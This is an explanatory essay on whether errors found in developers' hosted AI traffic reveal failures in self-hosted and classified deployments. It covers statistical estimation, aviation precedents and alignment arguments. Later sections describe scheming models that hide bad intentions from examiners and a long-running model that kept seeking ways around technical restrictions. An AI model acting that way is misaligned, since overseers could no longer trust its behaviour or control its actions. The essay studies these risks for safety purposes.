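# Does hosted AI traffic reveal the failures of high-stakes self-hosted deployments?

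## The question and the kinds of deployment it concerns

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much about their models' faults from records of how people use them. How complete those records are depends on where the model runs. Suppose someone asks the Claude app to summarize a long document, and the summary includes a claim that the document does not contain. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps the conversations from its consumer apps, so it may find the error through a complaint or an automated search of its logs. If an intelligence analyst gets the same sort of false claim from Claude Gov, the version Anthropic builds for US national-security agencies, Anthropic has no log to search. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the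 company cannot view the prompts that the US Department of War sends to Claude. A monitor on Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see those either.

The question is how much developers can learn about faults in the use they cannot see from the faults they find in the use they can see. A direct comparison would need logs from both kinds of use, and nobody appears to have published one, so the evidence is indirect. Much of the disagreement comes from people interpreting the question differently.

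### Who can see what

*Hosted traffic* means the requests sent to a model, and its replies, on servers that the model's developer controls. It comes from consumer apps and from the developer's API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. In a *self-hosted deployment*, the model runs on infrastructure that the customer or its contractor controls, and the developer does not ordinarily see the inputs or outputs. Some self-hosted systems are also *air-gapped*, meaning they have no physical or logical connection to outside networks, so no logs leave and no updates arrive automatically. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *safety stack* is the set of filters, monitors and standing instructions that surround a model in a product. It does not include behavior the model learned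 in training.

Actual arrangements are more various than a simple split between hosted and self-hosted would suggest.

| Arrangement | Who can see requests and replies | Who can change the model | Who runs the safety stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's own API | The developer, unless the contract rules out keeping them | The developer | The developer; customers can add their own checks |
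| A third party's commercial cloud | The customer and, on some terms, the cloud operator | The developer supplies versions; customers can fine-tune (retrain on their own examples) some of them | Mostly the cloud operator |
| Vendor-run service inside a classified cloud | The customer and, to an undisclosed extent, the developer's security-cleared staff | The developer | The developer |
| Contractor-run air-gapped installation | The customer and perhaps the contractor | Whoever installs a replacement on site | The customer or contractor |
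| Open-weight model run by the customer | The customer alone | The customer | The customer, if anyone |

Even in the top two rows the developer's view has gaps. Some business customers use the API under "zero data retention", meaning nobody stores their prompts or the replies. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and began to keep prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Businesses objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September that the company had changed course, a month after OpenAI announced a way to monitor traffic for safety without retaining it. Anthropic's *Covered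 Models* now allows eligible businesses, for a limited time, to use the strongest generally available models with zero retention. Automatic classifiers still check that traffic as it passes, so Anthropic can block a dangerous request and have no stored text to study afterwards.

In the third row, a company reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Anthropic sees none of the traffic, even though Bedrock is an ordinary commercial cloud. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer gets neither logs nor prompts. For Anthropic's strongest models, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, but it passes nothing on, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts and replies with OpenAI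 when customers use OpenAI's models in its cloud. It runs the filters and the abuse monitoring itself, and it lets approved customers switch off storage and human review. One exception is Claude Platform on AWS, a separate Amazon product for which Anthropic handles the retained data just as it does for its own API. A third party's cloud therefore fits neither definition neatly, but most of its use belongs with the unseen uses because the developer cannot learn from it.

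Classified deployments also differ in how much the developer can see. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service with a safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates, and with cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers "in the loop". This account, which OpenAI gave while publicly defending the contract, leaves out how many requests those employees may read. Anthropic's position on classified systems is close to that of a developer whose model sits behind an air gap. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), once it hands the model over, it cannot operate or access any classifier or other monitor that runs alongside the model. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage its own product. But the government later stopped contesting the point, and the court treated it as undisputed.

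### "Self-hosted" and "high-stakes" are separate properties

A use is high-stakes when a single failure can do serious harm. Whether it is self-hosted depends only on who controls the machines. A student who practises Spanish with an open-weight model on a laptop is self-hosting, with very little at risk. A parent who asks a consumer chatbot how much medicine to give a small child is using a hosted model, and an error could kill the child. Institutions also use hosted models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was using the general commercial model of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

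The two properties still often coincide, because the organisations with the most sensitive data also tend to do work in which mistakes cause harm. When Google made its Gemini models generally available in air-gapped form in August 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) presented the product as a solution for regulated industries that had been choosing between modern AI tools and control over their data.

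## What a sample can show about uses it does not contain

A student with a consumer app and an analyst on a classified network may use the same model for very different work. If the analyst's tasks are harder for the model, it will fail more often for the analyst. A developer that cannot observe the analyst's failure rate therefore has to account for the difference in tasks when estimating it. Statisticians have a standard method for this, but hosted traffic may not meet its requirements.

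### Reweighting hosted traffic

Suppose the developer sorts requests into kinds of task, such as summarizing a news article or translating an intercepted phone call. For each kind k, call its share of hosted traffic pₖ, its share of the unseen use qₖ, and the model's failure rate on it fₖ. The overall failure rate in either setting is the sum, over all the kinds, of the kind's share times its failure rate:

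> hosted failure rate = Σ pₖ × fₖ
>
> unseen failure rate = Σ qₖ × fₖ

The developer can estimate pₖ and fₖ from its own logs. To get from there to the unseen rate, it multiplies each term of the hosted sum by the ratio of the two shares:

> unseen failure rate = Σ pₖ × (qₖ / pₖ) × fₖ

This means counting each hosted conversation qₖ/pₖ times. If translation makes up 2% of hosted traffic and 10% of the unseen use, each translation in the hosted logs counts five times. Pollsters similarly give extra weight to the young voters they reach when they reach too few.

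The developer cannot observe the shares qₖ, but a customer could supply them without revealing any prompts, by reporting how many of its requests fall into each kind. An intelligence agency might regard even these counts as sensitive.

The formula also assumes that fₖ is the same in both settings, which is an empirical claim about how models behave. It is more plausible when the kinds are narrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely several small open-weight models were to give harmful answers to harmful requests. They then had another model reword each request 25 times while keeping its meaning. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of the 25 rewordings it was 19%. The worst case overstates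 the effect of a typical rewording. Still, a developer that treats all these requests as one kind, and measures the failure rate on its hosted users' phrasing, could badly misjudge the rate for people who write differently.

Finally, every kind of task in the unseen use must also occur in the hosted sample, a condition called *overlap*. Where pₖ is zero, the ratio qₖ/pₖ is undefined, and the developer has no conversations to reweight. Even with overlap, the method may not be useful if a kind of task is very rare in hosted traffic, because the estimate for the unseen use may then depend on a handful of conversations.

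These sums count all failures equally. To estimate harm, one would multiply each term by the average severity of a failure on that kind of task. That severity may differ between the two settings even if the failure rate does not.

### The rule of three

A developer who reads n conversations of some kind and finds no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*. If the rate is f, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean conversations rule out only rates above about 3%.

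The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast its misbehavior. They argue that with representative conversations, coverage largely becomes a practical matter of having enough conversations and good enough methods to find misbehavior in them. Before checking the results, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.003% takes about 100,000 conversations without such behavior, assuming perfect detection.

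Their argument is sound for traffic like their sample. But they left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with file attachments. Sampling more conversations from the same consumer product would not fill those gaps, and the sample was not meant to represent a classified network.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks and 1 in 100 special tasks, and that special tasks are much more common in the unseen use than in hosted traffic.

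| | Ordinary tasks | Special tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | |
| Share of hosted traffic | 99.99% | 0.01% | About 1 per 10,000 |
| Share of the unseen use | 80% | 20% | About 21 per 10,000 |

The same model fails about 20 times as often in the unseen use, but the developer might not be able to tell from its logs. A million hosted conversations would contain about 100 special tasks. On average, one of those would fail, along with about 100 ordinary tasks. The chance that no special task fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If one did fail, it would be one failure among about a hundred, and the developer might have no reason to single it out.

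If the developer knows the shares, it can reweight its logs. Each special conversation then counts 2,000 times (20% divided by 0.01%), and each ordinary one counts about 0.8 times. If the logs contain no special failures, which has a 37% chance, the estimate for the unseen use is 0.8 per 10,000. With exactly one, also a 37% chance, the estimate is about 21, which is right. There is a 26% chance of two or more, and two give an estimate of about 41. The estimate would be right on average over many sets of logs, but the developer has only one.

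A careful developer that found no special failures would report an upper bound along with the estimate of 0.8. By the rule of three, 100 special tasks with no special failures are compatible with a special failure rate of up to 3%. At 3%, the unseen rate would be about 61 per 10,000.

When the weights average one, the standard formula for effective sample size after reweighting divides the number of conversations by the average squared weight. Here, a million hosted conversations give about as much information as 2,500 drawn directly from the unseen use. Even that figure overstates how much the logs reveal about the failures that matter, because nearly all of them are on special tasks. The hosted logs contain 100 special tasks, as many as about 500 requests from the unseen use would contain.

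Suppose the developer then tries to fix the problem and wants to show that the failure rate on special tasks is now below 0.1%. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 special tasks without a failure, which would take about 30 million conversations to collect from hosted traffic. The true rate also has to be well below 0.1% for a run without failures to be likely. At 0.01%, the chance of no failures in 3,000 special tasks is about 74%.

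The result also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If special tasks made up 5% of the unseen use, the overall failure rate would be about 6 per 10,000, and if they made up half, it would be about 50. A developer that knows its model's failure rate on each kind of task precisely can still be wrong about the overall rate by a factor of eight if it can only guess how often the customer does each kind.

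### Sampling where failures are likely

Instead of waiting for 30 million conversations, the developer could write 3,000 special tasks, or pay experts to write them, and run the model on those. But someone has to know what the special tasks look like. If the written tasks are easier or tidier than the real ones, the resulting bound applies only to the written ones.

Researchers have developed more elaborate versions of this idea for failures that are rare even within one kind of task. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), plain sampling needs about 10 million questions to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate. The paper instead runs a small number of questions to learn which regions of the question space produce failures, samples more heavily from those regions, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. It reports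 standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models with error rates of roughly 0.1% to 0.01%. By the same formula, plain sampling would need between 10 million and 100 million questions to match that. This precision helps in comparing models, because models that all scored above 99.9% still differed by up to 2.4 times in their estimated failure rates.

Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's replies rather than to the questions. A model can reply differently each time it is asked the same question, so a question that looks safe after one try may get a harmful reply after thousands. They sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

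Because 10,000 tries per question takes a lot of compute, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations so that it would misbehave more often. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it, divided by how likely the unsafe version was. This is the same kind of ratio as qₖ/pₖ, with replies in place of tasks. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, so 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

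The twin must also satisfy an overlap condition, meaning that it must be able to give any reply the original could give. The researchers can guarantee this by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities. A developer trying to learn about a classified network cannot do the same, because it has none of the network's real tasks to mix into its sample. The method also needs access to the model's parameters and relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful. The researchers tested it only on single questions to small models that do not reason at length before answering.

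*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves, without access to the model's parameters. The method starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps the fraction that produces the worst replies, generates variations on those prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, a reply at least as bad as those from the prompts kept in the third round has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under the original random prompts. The method can produce an estimate with as few as 200 queries.

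The probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the source of the random prompts. The researchers warn that the figures are controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. That warning applies to any such figure, because a failure rate describes a model on a particular source of requests. More efficient sampling measures the rate more precisely for that source.

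Suppose the hosted traffic in the invented example had contained no special tasks. Even a billion hosted conversations would then leave the special failure rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. If special tasks were still 20% of the unseen use, the overall failure rate there could be anywhere from 0.8 per 10,000 to just over 20%. More hosted traffic would not narrow that range. Narrowing it would take new information, such as tests on special tasks written for the purpose, or a good reason to think the model handles special tasks much as it handles ordinary ones.

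### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen yet

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing but will occur once a model handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict them from a small test.

The researchers first estimate an *elicitation probability* for each question, the chance that a reply shows the bad behavior. A question that gets a harmless answer in testing might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities rise with the number of questions. The worst question out of 100,000 will usually be more likely to produce the behavior than the worst out of 100.

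To predict how much more dangerous the worst question in a larger set would be, the researchers convert each question's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, predicts that for many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line among the highest scores. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set.

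The researchers tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance to check their forecasts against. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

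This is useful to a developer that would otherwise have no warning, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The line depends on only ten data points, so a different test set can give quite a different forecast. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because that takes little compute, but a model can give harmful instructions in many other words. They never tested a forecast across more than three powers of ten, whereas going from a test of 1,000 questions to a billion real ones spans six.

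The most important assumption here is that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they did not study what happens when the source changes. They hope past use will often represent future use, which is reasonable for one product over a short time.

In the invented example, a test of 1,000 hosted conversations would contain no special task about 90% of the time. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary tasks, so the line would predict only how bad the worst ordinary task could get, even if special tasks had much higher scores.

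Angell and colleagues later improved on part of this work. Instead of using the fixed sentence, they estimated how likely a model was to give any harmful reply. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they could reliably predict the chance that the worst request in the remaining 70% would exceed a given level of risk. Because they divided the requests at random, both parts came from the same source, so their result doesn't show whether such predictions hold when the source changes.

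A customer could use either approach on its own logs, which would make the same-source assumption much easier to defend. An agency running a model behind an air gap could run its own prompts through the model many times, estimate their elicitation probabilities, and forecast the risk at ten or a hundred times its current use. It could report the result to the developer as a single number.

### How safety engineers credit a past record

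Long before chatbots, companies that had sold software for years wanted regulators to accept its good record as evidence that it would be safe somewhere new. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, allows this under the name *product service history*. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains what such a record has to show under DO-178B, the edition then in force. Its successor, DO-178C (2011), keeps the method. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has a similar provision called *proven in use*. It credits a component for documented operation of a specific configuration, under conditions the same as or close enough to the new ones.

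DO-178B defines service history as an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment while someone records its failures. The period has to be unbroken so that a company cannot leave out the bad months. Ferrell and Ferrell list six things on which the value of a record depends:

- control over which version of the software is in use
- the effectiveness of problem reporting
- the stability and maturity of the software
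- the relevance of the environment in which it ran
- the actual error rates
- the impact of any modifications

In practice, what a record shows about other uses depends on whether it covers the same version in a similar environment, with reliable error reporting and enough exposure. Hosted AI traffic meets some of these conditions well and others poorly.

An operating record applies to the software version that produced it. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that software no longer has a single history once only some customers install a vendor's patch. Only records from versions clearly similar to the intended one should count. DO-178B does not specify whether the count of operating time should restart after a major change.

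Developers often change their hosted models and the instructions and filters around them, while an air-gapped copy stays the same. Some customers fine-tune their copy, and Claude Gov is already a separate version. The condition comes closest to holding when a customer runs an unaltered copy of the hosted model behind the same filters.

Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of a program with 10,000 copies in public use, only 10 of which are doing something similar to the proposed new job. The company can count only the record of those 10 toward the new job. This is the overlap condition, and their diagram labels the part shared by the old and new settings "overlap". They also advise caution when the earlier use was less critical than the new one.

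Their example of an environment that changed is the American Patriot missile system. Engineers designed it to shoot down aircraft during fairly short attacks. In the 1991 Gulf War, soldiers used it against missiles and kept it running for days rather than hours. A small error in its clock grew over that time, and the system failed to intercept a missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A similar concern would arise if an institution left an AI model to work by itself for days when people knew the model mainly from short chats.

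Vendors often hear about only some of the faults in their software. Ferrell and Ferrell note that some users never report problems, and others work around a fault and stop mentioning it. Vendors may also prioritize a minor fault that many customers report over a dangerous one that affects a few. Customers may also use the software in ways the vendor cannot see.

Searchable logs give hosted AI developers an advantage here, but many of a language model's failures are hard to recognize even in a complete log. The handbook's worksheet includes a question about whether a product displays a message when something goes wrong, because some programs carry on with wrong results, as a chatbot does when it invents a claim in a summary.

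**Enough exposure.** Exposure should include only requests that test the use in question, even though hosted AI traffic seems strongest on this condition because people send language models billions of requests a day. Ferrell and Ferrell describe a software function that operates only during landing. Crediting it with every hour of flight would make little sense, because it was idle for most of them. Similarly, only about 100 of the million conversations in the invented example test the model on special tasks.

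Even a sample of relevant uses can be too small to show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. US aviation rules require some kinds of failure to be "extremely improbable", which engineers have traditionally taken to mean a probability of one in a billion or less. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. Ferrell and Ferrell found no accepted model of software reliability that came near showing such a low probability, and they concluded that service history may not be a suitable method for the most critical systems.

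They also say that a company with an incomplete record can find out which functions the old use never exercised and test those separately, or add independent checks around the software to limit the damage from an error. An AI developer could do the same for the kinds of task missing from its hosted traffic, provided that customers tell it what those are.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its guidance equipment came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well, and the software was almost unchanged. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the accident to a small part of that software.

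This part of the software aligned the guidance platform before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers left the software unchanged. The Board presumed that they had thought it unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

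While it ran, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in this kind of conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer. They had reasoned that this value was in no danger of growing too large. On Ariane 4 they were right, because the rocket's path kept the value within the limit during those first 40 seconds.

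Ariane 5 followed a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the value exceeded the limit and the backup guidance unit shut itself down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down a fraction of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

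The fault had been in the software throughout its successful use on Ariane 4. In the formula's terms, the conditions that triggered it had a share of zero in Ariane 4's flights, but they occurred on Ariane 5's first flight. No number of further Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the problem. The Board wrote that there was "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

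The comparison with AI has limits. The Ariane software would fail every time the value exceeded the limit, whereas a language model may fail on a task once in a hundred tries. The Ariane engineers were also better placed than most AI developers, because they knew the new rocket's path in advance. But the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the guidance unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit on it. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. When investigators ran the software with the actual flight data after the accident, it failed in the same way.

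## Arguments over whether behaviour carries over to higher stakes

Reweighting hosted traffic gives the right answer only if a model fails about as often on the same kind of task in hosted and self-hosted use. Researchers disagree about how far a model's good or bad behavior carries over to new circumstances. Most of them were addressing other questions, such as whether an AI that behaves well in tests will still do so once it could cause a catastrophe, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a model that moves from a public chatbot to a closed network.

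### The common-cause argument

All copies of a model share the same training, so they may share the same faults wherever they run. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

- The same trained parameters run in hosted products and in self-hosted deployments.
- Many defects come from those parameters and can appear on almost any task. Models make up facts, flatter users and claim to have finished work that they have not.
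- Hosted users send so many requests, of so many kinds, that such a defect soon appears in their traffic and the developer finds it.
- Therefore a developer that studies its hosted traffic will find most of the defects that matter in self-hosted use, usually before they do serious harm there.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no developer seems to have published all of it, but its appeal is easy to see. Suppose training has rewarded a model for answers that people like, and it now praises weak poems in the consumer app. An analyst who types a shaky theory about troop movements into a self-hosted copy may get the same eager agreement. If the developer corrects the habit for consumer users, the analyst probably benefits too, as long as the analyst's copy gets the update.

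The argument that behaviour carries over is a much stronger basis for expecting a known defect to turn up elsewhere than for ruling out an unknown one. Widespread flattery in chats is a good reason to expect flattery on a classified network. The absence of sabotage in chats is weaker evidence that there will be none on that network, because a chat may offer nothing to sabotage.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) comes closest to the step about learning from hosted use. It defends *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. OpenAI expects AI to improve gradually, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This claim is about carry-over from one model to its successor, and OpenAI does not claim that consumer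 use shows how a model will behave for an army or a hospital. Even for later models, it calls lessons from earlier ones "useful but not definitive". It also expects that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users, which would leave it less varied traffic to learn from.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tips the company towards releasing models unless it has indisputable evidence of immediate danger. His objection is stronger where the developer cannot see how its models are used, because it will rarely come across evidence of danger there.

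Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) about whether developers can correct misbehavior. He relies mainly on automated audits, in which one model sets up an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to get the tested model to misbehave, and another model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Leike adds that user impressions are consistent with the audits, but he does not claim that consumer traffic reveals how a model will fail elsewhere. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but, as the title indicates, he does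 not think the larger problem is solved.

The best hint that ordinary and high-stakes faults have a common cause comes from *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), in which Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in ordinary chats. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. Behavior in ordinary chats may reflect a general safety quality that also governs behavior when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or refusing too little, in which case the match is little evidence about rarer and more dangerous behavior. One test would be to score the models only on the rare behavior, such as deceiving or undermining their overseers,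 and check whether the two rankings still match. Even then, the ranking would show which models are safer without showing how often any of them will fail in a particular job.

The premise that the same parameters run everywhere is the easiest to check, and it is sometimes false. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that commercial labs work with militaries to fine-tune their models on military data. Fine-tuning may leave most defects in place, but it can also add new ones. Leike's own evidence suggests that this could happen easily. He reports that simple additions to the training data are very effective at making models behave better, and he warns that making an equally capable evil version of Claude would also be "pretty easy". A customer could check whether its version still resembles the hosted one by running the same prompts through both and comparing the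 failures.

### Behavior that depends on context

A language model's output depends on all the text it receives, including the operator's standing instructions, any documents, tool output and the conversation so far. Two unaltered copies of a model compute the same function but receive different inputs, and Sheahan and Carroll note that a model's behavior is "always conditional on the context that elicits it". This challenges the premise that defects belong to the model. A defect may arise only when the model is combined with certain instructions, tools or data, and hosted traffic may not contain that combination.

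Some misbehavior can occur only in the right circumstances. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work alone for long periods showed unwanted behavior during limited internal use that tests before deployment had missed. It often kept looking for ways around technical restrictions that had made earlier models give up. A model can do this only if it meets a restriction and has the tools and time to try to get past it, and a short chat usually provides none of these. OpenAI also found that a series of steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something the company would never have approved. A reviewer who sampled single exchanges from such a run could easily miss the problem.

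The same account gives some support to the common-cause argument. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed within bounds for longer. Forgetting instructions is a general weakness that a careful reader of long hosted chats might notice, but only a long task with real tools would show what it can lead to.

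A change of instructions alone can change how a model behaves. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She attributes the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler to xAI's own change to Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions. The public noticed quickly because Grok was replying in public. A customer that self-hosts a model usually writes its own system prompt, and only the customer's staff are there to notice any bad effects.

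Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that nobody can establish that a system is safe in general, only that it is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They compare this to aviation, where the FAA approves a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and has no test for vehicles of every type. They conclude that scores on general tasks are weak evidence of how a model will perform at gathering intelligence or finding targets. They were criticizing benchmarks, which are usually much narrower than hosted traffic, so their argument is weaker when applied to a billion varied conversations. But it still applies to any kind of task missing from those conversations.

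One reply is that hosted traffic includes far more than short chats. Businesses already run agents through developers' APIs, with tools, private data and permission to act, and coding agents can work for hours. Hosted use is therefore probably varied enough to reveal defects in agents that write ordinary software. To see whether this holds for other deployments, a customer could list the tools, types of data and permissions that its deployment gives the model, and the developer could check which of these combinations occur in its logs.

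Another reply is that high-stakes use usually starts with supervised, low-stakes tasks, so people would see context-dependent failures before the failures could do much damage. Nobody appears to have argued this for self-hosted models. The closest source is OpenAI's account of its long-running model. The company started with limited access, watched what the model did, paused when it saw problems, and restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. An institution behind an air gap could follow the same steps.

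According to this reply, hosted traffic will miss some failures, but those failures would first appear before a mistake could do serious harm. The argument depends on the institution's monitoring as well as its caution. OpenAI had people studying the model's behavior and the means to retrain it, whereas a hospital or a ministry may have neither. A trial may also lack the circumstances that matter, for example if the model drafts reports during the trial and can send orders afterwards. To find out how well trials work, institutions could record every kind of failure they find and whether it first appeared before or after they gave the model more authority. If most of the serious kinds first appeared afterwards, supervised trials would offer little protection.

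### Models that recognize real stakes

Besides being incomplete, hosted traffic could mislead if a model behaves well when mistakes have minor consequences but differently once it recognizes that its actions have serious ones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem for advanced AI in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He distinguishes *safe inputs*, where people can accept the risk of testing a system, from *dangerous inputs*, which give the system a real chance of escaping human control. People can't directly test a system on dangerous inputs without risking that loss of control, so they have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its good behavior extends to dangerous ones. A bad enough failure leaves nobody able to try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

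Predicting how a system will behave at higher stakes is harder if it is *scheming*, which roughly means hiding bad intentions so that people will give it the access it needs to act on them. A schemer tries to behave as a trustworthy system would, so studying its behaviour may not expose it.

In an invented example, a developer starts out giving its model a 50% chance of being well behaved, a 49% chance of having an ordinary defect that shows up in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and a 1% chance of being a schemer that never slips in hosted use. It then reads 100,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong. A model with the ordinary defect would produce such a clean record only about once in 22,000 times, so the developer can all but rule that out. But a well-behaved model and a schemer would both always produce a clean record, so their probabilities both roughly double, to about 98% and 2%. Reading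 a billion more clean conversations would not lower the chance that the model is a schemer.

The calculation assumes a schemer that never slips, and Carlsmith thinks a real one might be too incompetent or incoherent to manage that. If it slipped once in a million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about a thousand slips. So the volume of hosted traffic gives some protection against clumsy schemers, if someone recognizes a slip.

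In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good behavior would have to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, and that some problems may not appear until an AI can defeat the people in charge of it. He adds that an AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive its examiners, so they cannot rely on its behavior to learn what it is like.

Yudkowsky is writing about superhuman AI, and his example of a dangerous option is killing and replacing the programmers. A model that summarizes medical records in a hospital basement has no comparable option. He is also mostly concerned with what happens as a system becomes more intelligent, whereas moving a model to a closed network gives the same model different work. Carlsmith thinks the effects of that second kind of change are easier to predict. He would rather give a kind and honest person the chance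 to rob him than give that person the same chance after a drug had made them much cleverer.

A model that recognizes high stakes could behave differently even if it isn't scheming. It might learn from its training data that people write differently about serious matters, and so handle a battlefield report differently from a school essay. This could make it more careful, in which case hosted traffic would overstate the failure rate in high-stakes work. But without scheming, the error could go in either direction, and nobody can tell which by reasoning alone.

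Carlsmith replies to the pessimists that researchers can practise on safe changes in an AI's situation. Suppose an AI has never talked to a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and its developers want to be sure that it won't press a forbidden button when it first does. They can train it on other people, leave the fans of several other teams out of the training, and then check that it doesn't press the button with those fans either. If it passes, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans. A developer could do something similar by holding back whole kinds of hosted task, such as legal or medical work, and checking whether the rest of the traffic predicts the failure rates on them.

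This method supports the premise that behaviour is a property of the model, but only for changes that resemble those in the practice runs. Carlsmith concedes that the step to dangerous inputs may differ from every change researchers can study safely. The method also depends on the AI not trying to mislead them.

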